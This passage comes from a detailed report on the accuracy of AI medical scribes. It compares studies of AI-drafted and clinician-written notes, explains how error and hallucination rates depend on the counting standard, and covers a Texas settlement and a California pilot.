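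The hospital had asked the former physician to get Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he never replied. In October 2025, 13 months after the meeting, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario told the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly.

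## The Veterans Health Administration: AI notes against human notes

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US military, compared AI notes with human ones, which Ontario's test did not do. *Rapid evaluation of artificial intelligence technology used for ambient dictation in primary care* (Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five test cases. Two other studies found AI notes roughly equal to human ones or slightly better. The results differ partly because the studies used different kinds of human notes. Some used careful write-ups of a recording, and another used ordinary notes from a busy clinic.

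### Five acted visits

In each case, an actor played the patient opposite a real clinician, and the researchers recorded the audio. Eleven AI scribes each drafted a note from the recording, and three people also wrote notes from it. The study's 18 human note-takers were physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The study had 30 raters. Federal Practitioner reports that six of them scored the notes for each case without knowing which ones AI had written.

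Raters scored the notes using a modified version of the 2012 Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). In the original, a rater scores a note from 1 to 5 on whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. A "synthesised" note reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and of what to do about it. The VHA version replaces "up to date" with two items, freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias. Total scores on its ten items range from 10 to 50.

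Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives the scores for all five cases:

| Case | Sound | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | Clear | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
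| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The back pain visit accounts for more than half of the total gap. Human notes averaged 41.2 across the five cases and AI notes 32.6, but without that visit the averages are 40.5 and 35.7. Reddy told a medical conference that the AI notes for this noisy visit were "essentially half as good" as the human ones (Melillo, 2026). That comparison understates the gap, because the lowest possible score is 10. The AI notes earned about a quarter of the points available above that minimum, and the human notes earned about 85%.

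People who listened to the same noisy recording wrote the highest-scoring notes in the study, so the speech must have been intelligible. The speech recognisers probably missed much of the conversation, leaving the drafting models little to summarise. But the researchers did not record the same visit in a quiet room, so something else about the case may have contributed. The effect of the masks is even less clear, because the gap for the masked visit was only slightly larger than for the heart failure visit, which had clear audio. Melillo also describes masks in the noisy visit, whereas noise and masks are separate cases in the other reports.

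The two visits with accented speech had the smallest gaps, and neither was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that accents don't make AI notes worse, because a real difference of three points could easily go undetected with only three human notes per case. In larger tests, speech recognition has done worse with some accents.

AI notes scored lower on all ten items. The widest gaps were in thoroughness (1.23 points out of 5), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03), according to HealthDay (2026). The gap was 0.9 for freedom from hallucination and 0.7 for freedom from bias. These averages pool all five cases, so the back pain visit probably accounts for a large part of each gap.

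### Drafts from 2024 and unhurried note-takers

The AI notes are probably about two years older than the publication. The study was part of a "technology sprint", a vendor competition that the VHA sponsored. According to Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024), the Department of Veterans Affairs, the VHA's parent, opened its sprint in January 2024 and presented the awards on 21 May. If this was the same sprint, the scribes wrote their notes in the first half of 2024, and the scores are weak evidence of how well current products perform.

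The contracts also prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so a hospital cannot find out whether its scribe was among the better ones. One of the 11 products could have matched the human note-takers without this showing in the average.

The department went ahead with AI scribes before the paper was published. It planned pilot contracts with two winners of the sprint, Abridge and Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, FedScoop reported. After a pilot at about ten medical centres in late 2025, it began extending scribes to every facility, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026).

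The human notes were unusual too. Their writers worked from a recording, without the constraints of a real clinic, such as another patient waiting. Reddy opened his conference talk by reminding doctors of the evenings they spend finishing notes at home. In practice, an AI scribe would replace those notes, which may well be worse than the human notes in the study. On the other hand, the study's note-takers had never seen the patient, and none was a professional scribe, who might have done better.

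The study also compared finished human notes with unedited AI drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that the study therefore did not cover the common case where a clinician corrects the draft before it enters the chart. Reddy and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a scribe's output as a draft that needs review and editing.

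### Two studies with better results for AI

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compared AI notes with doctors' notes at an Australian hospital service. In 2024, the researchers ran a scribe silently in five outpatient clinics on the Gold Coast while the doctors documented their visits as usual. They scored 18 pairs of notes on eight items, for a maximum of 40 points. The AI notes averaged 37.06 and the doctors' notes 34.56.

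These human notes came from real patients in working clinics, which makes them a better baseline than the VHA's, but the scoring was much weaker. One senior clinician from the project team rated every pair, apparently knowing which note the AI had written. He checked the notes against the scribe's own transcript, so he would miss any words it had transcribed wrongly. He scored only the AI notes for hallucination, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference.

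Clinicians found more problems once they began using the scribe. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, including medications, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. In one published example, the draft's plan left out an antibiotic that the patient was to keep taking daily until surgery, and the clinician added it before filing the note.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison run by the scribe vendor Suki, used recordings of 97 real visits in five specialties from October 2024. Four of the five authors listed Suki as an affiliation. For each visit, Suki's software wrote one note, and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the audio and transcript. Two evaluators from the same specialty scored both notes without being told their source.

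The physicians' notes scored slightly higher, averaging 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.20 for the AI notes. Evaluators found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Even so, they preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, and had no preference in the rest.

One physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty, so the outcome depended heavily on who that was. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the two evaluators preferred the physician's note in 88% and 65% of comparisons. In general medicine, they preferred it in 30% and 10%. The recordings were easier than average, because the researchers excluded any that had very poor sound, were in a language other than English or contained information that could identify the patient. Only 126 of the 930 visits they screened qualified.

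The next table shows how far AI notes scored above (+) or below (−) human notes on five items, each out of 5.

| Item | VHA | Memon and colleagues | Palm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | −1.23 | +0.61 | +0.43 |
| Organised | −1.06 | +0.78 | +0.18 |
| Useful | −1.03 | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Succinct | Lower | +0.44 | −0.67 |
| Accurate | Lower | −0.17 | −0.15 |

Accuracy is the only one of these items on which AI notes scored lower in all three studies. The difference on the Gold Coast is small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible. A language model can fill every heading with tidy prose, which helps a note seem thorough and organised even when some of it is wrong.

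### What people get wrong in their own notes

Doctors also write things that did not happen, so the word "hallucination" can apply to their notes as well as to software's, as it does in the 20% figure for physicians. Many electronic records offer templates that insert standard text, such as a list of normal examination findings, which the clinician is supposed to correct. If Dr Lind had used a template for Mrs Hale's note, it could have inserted the same false line about her throat that the scribe did.

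Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared notes with video recordings of 49 visits to 11 clinicians at veterans' clinics in the Midwest, where nobody used a scribe. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that reviewers could not find in the transcript. The researchers thought templates were a likely cause. Some of these entries may still have been accurate, because a doctor can examine a throat, for example, without describing it aloud.

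Omissions were even more common. Only 15 of the 49 notes covered the medical issues the patient had brought up. Psychological or social problems appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician mentioned them first, but in only 45% when the patient did.

Weiner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a team led by a different Weiner sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians, who did not know which patients were actors. The notes from 105 visits contained 181 false findings and omitted 455 real ones, or about 1.7 false and 4.3 missing findings per visit. Because the doctors were working under ordinary conditions, this is probably the best available estimate of how often people make mistakes in notes.

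A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe should therefore consider the difference between the two error rates. In Palm and colleagues' study, the difference was 11 percentage points in the physicians' favour, which is much less alarming than 31% on its own. The study recorded only whether a note contained a hallucination, so an invented detail about a patient's holiday would count the same as an invented drug.

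The result could shift in either direction depending on which human notes the AI notes are compared with. *Medical scribes* (2016) found that human scribes' notes scored slightly higher than physicians' own ordinary notes, at least for some types of visit, so ordinary physician notes may be fairly easy to beat. In their preprint, Palm and colleagues acknowledged that a treating doctor with no time pressure would probably write a considerably better note than the study's physicians wrote from recordings. The limitations section of the journal version omits this point.

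### How far to trust the scale

All of these quality scores come from the PDQI-9, and raters do not always agree when they use it. In 2017, emergency department staff at Cabrini, a private hospital in Melbourne, scored 217 notes from doctors working alone or with human scribes. Two raters scored each note. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement on which notes are better and 0 means none. One note received 18 points out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other. When nine raters scored the same four notes, chosen as examples of good and poor quality, their scores did not reliably separate the good from the poor.

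The Cabrini raters had no training in the scale and spent about three minutes on each note, compared with seven to ten minutes when the scale's developers tested it. They also had no recording to check accuracy against, so one rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy. Raters with training and access to the audio may do better.

Palm and colleagues did give their evaluators the audio, and reported high agreement in most specialties. But their measure, called rWG, can be high even when raters cannot tell good notes from bad. It compares the spread of the actual scores with the spread that would result if raters picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random:

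rWG = 1 − (variance of the actual scores ÷ variance of random scores)

Random scores from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2. If one rater gives a note 4 and the other gives it 5, the variance is 0.5, so rWG is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, which Palm and colleagues would class as high. If the raters each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every note, they would match half the time and the average rWG would be about 0.88, although their scores would contain no information about the notes. This is a concern because most of the average scores in the study were close to 4.

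The VHA's main result probably holds even if its raters often disagreed. The same six people scored the human and AI notes for a case, so a strict rater would have marked down both kinds of note. Random disagreement also tends to make real differences harder to detect, and it is very unlikely to produce a gap of 23.5 points. Disagreement matters more for the smaller gaps, for judgements about a single note and for comparisons between studies with different raters.

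The total score is also weak because it counts every item equally. If Mrs Hale's note gives her losartan dose as 15 mg instead of 50 mg, a rater might take two points off for accuracy. A correct but wordy note could lose the same two points for succinctness and get the same total, though only the first note could lead a pharmacist to supply the wrong dose.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer study would compare the notes that clinicians sign, with and without a scribe, on real visits during a normal working day. Visits should be randomly assigned to use the scribe or not, so that keen clinicians or simple cases are not concentrated in one group. The nearest study may be Morey and colleagues' comparison of Abridge's scribe with human scribes in 710 emergency visits, which *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises. Note quality was similar for adults but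 lower with the AI for children. Physicians typed more of the note themselves when they used the AI, so the similar scores for adults may partly reflect their extra work.

Reviewers would need the original audio for both groups, not just a transcript from the scribe. They should count false statements and omissions under one rule, record how serious each is, and score quality separately. Tierney and Lee, whose editorial accompanied the VHA study, also wanted researchers to define how much each aspect of quality matters and to include patients' views.

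Doctors may write more carefully when they know that researchers will check their notes. Hidden recorders would help with this problem. The same actor could present the same case to doctors who use a scribe and doctors who don't. The doctors would have to agree to such visits in advance, but they would not know which patient was the actor. The researchers would know exactly what the actor had told each doctor.

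## A count of errors in three products, and why published rates disagree

Researchers disagree about what counts as an error in a medical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects error rates. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and confirmed at least one error in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3%. When AI models reviewed a sample of these notes under different rules, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%.

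### How the researchers found the errors

Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians seeing actors, and 45 were simulated American visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. They do not name the three products, calling them Scribe A, Scribe B and Scribe C. Scribes B and C worked from audio. Scribe A worked from a written transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats. The researchers collected the notes in June and August 2026, so these results are more than a year newer than those from Ontario and the VHA.

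Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, read each note alongside its transcript twelve times. On eleven passes it looked for one kind of failure each time, such as a wrong dose, and on the twelfth it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute the 5,898 alleged errors. They were told to reject an alleged error if there was any defensible reason to, or if they were in doubt. An alleged error counted if both models upheld it, and when they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. In the end, 618 were counted, about one in ten. Claude rejected 90.6% and GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3%, so Claude was the stricter of the two, even though reviewing its own proposals might have made it lenient.

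The 618 findings include duplicates, because two passes could find the same mistake. The researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 separate errors, though another way of grouping them gives between 352 and 529. Duplicates do not affect the 31.3% figure, which counts each note once.

Clinicians checked a small part of the result. Fox, a physician, judged 21 of the 618 findings without knowing which alleged errors the models had upheld, and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 findings in a separate sample. But the two samples also contained 13 alleged errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of those too, so they turned down only one of 46 items. They may have tended to accept whatever they saw, or the models may have rejected many real errors. The second explanation is plausible because the models had rated those 13 as highly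 important. The search will also have missed some errors, so 31.3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The researchers work for Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading hospitals to measure error rates. They used none of the company's commercial products in the study. They published their instructions to the models and all 618 findings, so outsiders can repeat the method on other notes. They did not publish the notes they studied, because the vendors' terms restrict it, so outsiders cannot recheck those.

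### What the scribes got wrong

The table shows the six largest groups of findings and one smaller group.

| Failure | Findings | Separate errors (estimate) | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 32 | 22 | A |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C |
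| Physical examination that never happened | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | Not given | 11 | A, B, C |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A, B |

Some of the medication errors changed the dose. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and Scribe B recorded half that amount. Others changed the drug. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but Scribe C recorded nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. It also recorded Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin, as the antihistamine cetirizine.

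An invented allergy may be the most dangerous example in the study. A clinician asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, and the answer was inaudible on the recording. Scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so this entry could lead a colleague to withhold it.

The scribes filled other gaps in the same way. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. It described another patient, who had given his name as John Smith, as a 32-year-old woman. A pain that "started yesterday" was recorded as starting mid-morning on 9 August 2026, a date the software had apparently worked out from the day of the test.

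In a hospital, the electronic record would often supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit, so the test probably exaggerates how often scribes invent these details. If the invented details are not counted, 140 of the 177 faulty notes still contain an error, and the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Scribes B and C described physical examinations in notes from ten remote consultations, where none was possible. During one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. The description came from the conversation, unlike the invented throat examination in Mrs Hale's draft, but the note presented the patient's account as a clinician's observation, which a colleague would reasonably give more weight. In another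 note, a temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the clinician's measurements, and the scribe had changed it from 37°C to an impossible 13.7°C.

Some notes also recorded actions that had only been planned or discussed as if they had happened. One clinician said that reception still had to arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), but Scribe C documented it as performed that day. If the patient never gets the appointment, the next doctor may assume that someone has already looked at the result. Another clinician discussed choosing between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.

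Scribe A often left out the diagnosis. When one clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, Scribe A's note included the advice but not the reason for it. All three products also sometimes weakened urgent warnings. One clinician gave sudden weight gain as a reason to seek urgent help, but Scribe A's note listed it as a reason to book a routine appointment. A similar change to Mrs Hale's note would make coughing up blood a reason for a routine follow-up.

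The retracted treatment was a thumb splint. The clinician proposed it, immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica" and chose a brace for the arm instead. Scribes A and B recorded the thumb splint as applied. The researchers had no category for this error, because the clinician had said the words before taking them back. A check like Nabla's, which searches the transcript for proof of each fact, might miss it for the same reason. All 11 findings come from one consultation, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

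AI models rated 476 of the 617 confirmed errors as critical, based on how likely they were to affect treatment or safety. The earlier steps had already removed many minor errors, so this doesn't mean that most errors in AI notes are serious.

### Why the 31.3% does not rank products or describe a clinic

The share of notes with a confirmed error was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Scribe A had an easier task because it started from an accurate written transcript and did not have to recognize speech, so its errors must have arisen in the drafting step. The difference between Scribes B and C is too small to matter, and their order reverses when the invented identities and dates are excluded.

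The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. The scribes made errors in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings, 28.3% of notes from the American visits, and only 18.3% of notes from the consultations with planted traps. The traps therefore did not inflate the overall rate. A study that used only the British recordings would have reported a much higher rate for the same products.

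None of these figures comes from an ordinary clinic, where conversations tend to be longer and messier. The researchers also did not ask clinicians to write notes from the same consultations, so their study, unlike the VHA study, cannot show whether clinicians would have made fewer errors.

### How one instruction changed the count

The review standard is the rule a reviewer uses to decide whether a discrepancy counts as an error. To measure its effect, Fox and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a new instruction for judging the 1,295 alleged errors in 115 of the notes. It now had to uphold any alleged error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

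In the next table, "strict" means strict about accepting an alleged error, so a strict reviewer finds fewer errors than a lenient one.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

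The lenient instruction led Claude to uphold about eight and a half times as many alleged errors as the strict one did. Claude changed its answer from reject to uphold on 902 of them and never from uphold to reject. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5.5 alone, the rate in the paper's title would have been closer to one note in two.

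The count depends on the standard much more for some kinds of error than for others. A reviewer can check an alleged wrong dose against the transcript, and the models upheld 32.2% of those even under the strict instruction. Whether a sentence belongs under another heading is a matter of judgement, so a reviewer can nearly always defend leaving it where it is. In the sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the alleged misplacements, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Under the strict standard, the misplaced mention of the penicillin rash in Mrs Hale's draft would probably not have counted as an error.

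Counts of omissions have a similar problem. The panel upheld only 6.1% of the alleged omissions, compared with 24.6% of the alleged fabrications. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, later reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions. It classed 17 as too unimportant to count and 10 as facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. This helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed errors, although they were the majority in most earlier audits.

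Neither 28% nor 97% is the true error rate, because the two instructions set different standards for what counts as an error. A hospital that wants to know how much its doctors will have to correct should use something like the lenient standard. The strict standard is more useful for finding mistakes that few people would dispute, although it will miss some errors that matter. A hospital could report both rates if it says which standard produced each.

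### Two audits that looked mainly for omissions

Reported hallucination rates for AI-written medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers. Researchers use different review standards and count different things. Some report the share of notes with an error, while others report the share of sentences or of important facts.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reported the share of notes that contained errors. Biro's team turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which researchers and medical residents read aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors, or 2.9 per note. Of the 44 notes, 31 (70%) had at least one error.

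That is more than twice the rate in the newer study, even though a tidy script should make a scribe's job easier. The team submitted the paper in August 2024, so the products were older and may have been worse. But the residents could report anything that seemed wrong to them, and nobody tried to refute each alleged error as the AI panel did, so their standard was probably closer to the lenient one. The sample is also small, and four notes came from each script, so one awkward conversation could affect several results.

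The two scribes differed in the kinds of mistakes they made. Omissions, such as not saying which ear a finding referred to, made up 83% of the errors in the first product and 54% in the second. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of errors in the first and 25% in the second. The same reviewers judged both products, so differences in the review standard are unlikely to explain this gap.

*Evaluating the quality and safety of ambient digital scribe platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on 14 simulated visits and graded the notes against a list of what each should contain. On average, 26.3% of the key clinical facts were missing or wrong, according to the review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. Omissions accounted for 76.3% of the errors.

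The 26.3% is the average share of expected facts that were missing or wrong in a note, not the share of notes with an error, so it does not show that these five scribes did better than the two in Biro's test. If a note should contain 20 key facts, an average of about five would be missing or wrong, and almost every note could have an error. A list of expected facts also makes omissions easier to find, because the reviewer can check for each fact instead of having to notice that one is absent.

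Quite different studies can report similar error rates when they count the same unit, such as the share of notes with an omission. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors reviewed their own AI notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed omission in 15.4% of notes. The similarity may be a coincidence, since having doctors check their own notes is a very different method from having AI models try to refute each other's findings.

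### What 1.47% of sentences means for a note

The lowest figure in the published range comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), whose researchers all worked for the scribe vendor Tortus. They recruited 50 doctors to compare notes with transcripts sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in 450 notes (1.47%). They also found that the notes left out relevant information from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

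Most of these consultations came from the same British collection used in the newer study, which found errors in 43.4% of notes. The models were different, and Tortus used GPT-4 on written transcripts, so speech recognition errors could not affect its results. But much of the gap between 1.47% and 43.4% exists because the Tortus study counted sentences, while the newer one counted notes.

Dividing 12,999 sentences by 450 notes gives an average of 28.9 sentences per note. Suppose that each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and that a hallucination in one sentence makes another no more or less likely. The chance that a 29-sentence note contains at least one is then:

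1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

So a rate of 1.47% per sentence could mean that about 35% of notes contain a hallucination. The true share in this study was probably lower, because hallucinations were not independent. The researchers tried 18 setups on 25 consultations each, mostly with different prompts. In one setup, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts, and the resulting 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Even if each of the other 137 had been in a different note, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) could have contained one, so the estimate of 35% is close to the maximum.

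Hallucinations also tend to occur together within a note. If the model gets Mrs Hale's losartan dose wrong, the same wrong dose may appear in both the medication list and the plan, making two faulty sentences in one note. If hallucinations usually came in groups of three, the 191 sentences would affect only about 64 notes, or 14%. The paper does not report how many notes had at least one hallucination.

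The average also combines prompts with very different results. With one of the better prompts, 25 notes contained three hallucinations, so at most 12% of the notes had any. One of the 18 setups apparently consisted of notes that clinicians wrote, so 1.47% is not purely an AI error rate.

The 450 notes contained 1,712 omissions, an average of 3.8 per note. Adding the hallucinations gives about 4.2 errors per note, more than the 2.9 in Biro's audit. Someone who compared only the headline figures of 1.47% and 70% would conclude that the notes in Biro's audit had more errors.

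The reviewers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 from hallucinations. A vendor that advertises only its hallucination rate therefore leaves out the larger source of major errors.

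The paper also concludes that the best prompts made fewer errors than people do. That comparison uses an estimate of one error and four omissions per human note from an earlier study, whose reviewers may have applied a different standard. In the researchers' own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions. The researchers also refined their prompts by testing them repeatedly on a small set of consultations, so the best ones may do less well on new conversations.

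### When a conclusion counts as a hallucination

A good note contains conclusions that nobody said in those words, and reviewers have to decide which are legitimate. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much this decision affects the hallucination rate in AI notes based on 100 transcripts. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

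The researchers used a second AI model to check each note against its transcript. At first, it marked every claim that the transcript did not explicitly support, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The researchers then told it to accept medical synonyms and reasonable clinical inferences, and gave it access to a medical knowledge base. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found.

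Many of the claims the first checker rejected were plainly correct. A patient said he took Zestril, and the note listed lisinopril, which is the same drug. The checker also rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". Counting these as errors would only encourage vendors to copy patients' words into notes.

The second standard has the opposite weakness. In the paper's transcript, a doctor orders tests for a man with stomach pain and never says what he thinks is wrong. The draft note gives a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, which the researchers count as a valid inference. The diagnosis may well be right, but the next doctor to read the signed note will take it for the first doctor's conclusion. The draft also suggests referring the man to a specialist, which the doctor had not mentioned.

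This distinction affects regulation in Australia. Fox and colleagues explain that a scribe counts as a medical device there if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes conversations. An inference that improves a scribe's score under the second standard could therefore bring the product under stricter rules.

The printed draft also says that the man has a smoking history of 15 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year), but he had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. US guidelines use 20 pack-years as a threshold for lung cancer screening, so if he smoked a pack and a half a day, the note could wrongly suggest that he does not qualify. The paper's list of disputed claims does not include this one, perhaps because a plausible number can look like an ordinary summary even to people studying hallucinations.

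The similar rates of 9.1% and 10.4% do not show which standard is right. Two reviewers can reach the same average while flagging different claims, and the human reviewers may have made the same allowances as the checker.

Clinicians and automated checkers disagreed much more in *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*. Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), who all had ties to the vendor they were evaluating, compared AI and clinician notes from 385 simulated consultations in five countries. Fox and colleagues report that the study's automated checker found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%.

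The clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the faulty notes, or the checker may have flagged things that did not matter. Asking more clinicians might not resolve this. In a related study by Bergman's team, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A vendor could truthfully advertise either rate, and a buyer couldn't tell from the number alone whether it came from the clinicians or the checker.

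### An advertised rate in Texas

England's health service tells hospitals to obtain a scribe's error rate from the supplier but does not set a standard way to measure it, so vendors can choose a favourable definition. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information in its notes, but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

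Hospitals can run their own tests, and the method behind the 31.3% figure is free to use. Running the AI models on 565 notes cost about $530, and it takes much less time than playing the recordings to the scribes. A small test gives only a rough answer. With 115 notes, the researchers' 95% confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates are ten percentage points apart. A hospital that uses real visits would have to send complete transcripts and notes to outside AI companies, so it would need suitable privacy agreements first.

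In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over the error rate it advertised. Pieces, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law, and the settlement did not include a fine.

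A hospital could not compare this rate with any other without knowing how "severe" was defined and whether the 100,000 were sentences or whole summaries. If they were sentences, and each summary had 29, the rate per summary could be up to 29 times as high.

Such a low rate would also be very hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 items and find no severe hallucinations. The 50 doctors in the Tortus study checked 12,999 sentences. Under the settlement, Pieces agreed that when it advertises such figures, it will either disclose how it defines and calculates them or hire an independent auditor to assess its product's performance.

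## A California pilot: whether clinicians catch the errors before signing

Fox and colleagues point out that the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. The signature protects patients only if clinicians can recognise errors and read the drafts closely enough to find them. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that published research has not shown either to be true.

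A pilot at the University of California, Davis, offers some evidence because doctors there rated drafts of notes from visits they had conducted themselves. Nobody checked the notes they went on to sign, so the pilot shows errors in the drafts but only indirectly whether the doctors caught them.

### Errors that doctors found in their own drafts

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe the pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The project team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356. They usually rated a draft on the day of the visit, using a short form that covered omissions, hallucinations, bias, and "accidental inclusions", meaning things somebody had said that the draft recorded incorrectly or attributed to the wrong person.

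The doctors reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, accidental inclusions in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. The paper calls the other 94.7% free from significant errors, but many of them had milder ones. Only 68% of all drafts raised no concerns.

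The summary of the preprint, *Quality of clinical notes created by ambient-listening generative AI*, gave different figures from the published version for the same 356 drafts. It reported that "over 80%" were free from significant errors and 2.5% had a serious error. Neither version explains the change. The 2.5% matches the nine drafts with a hallucination rated 4 or 5, whereas the published 5.3% covers all four kinds of error. "Over 80%" may be the 82% of drafts that had no omission. If so, the preprint reported figures for single kinds of error as if they covered all four.

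Some of the serious errors could have changed a patient's treatment. One draft had an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another had an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Others listed diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, gave a wrong dose in the plan, or left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. One left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, which can be early signs of cancer.

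Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious. The doctors gave a 4 or 5 to nine of the 41 hallucinations and seven of the 64 omissions. These ratings were personal judgements, and some are debatable. One doctor gave only a 2 to a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own, although another clinician might prescribe based on that entry.

If the sample was typical, a doctor who uses the scribe for 20 visits a day would get about one draft a day with a potentially serious error. The real number could be higher, because the doctors worked from memory and could report only the errors they noticed.

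### Why an unedited note is hard to interpret

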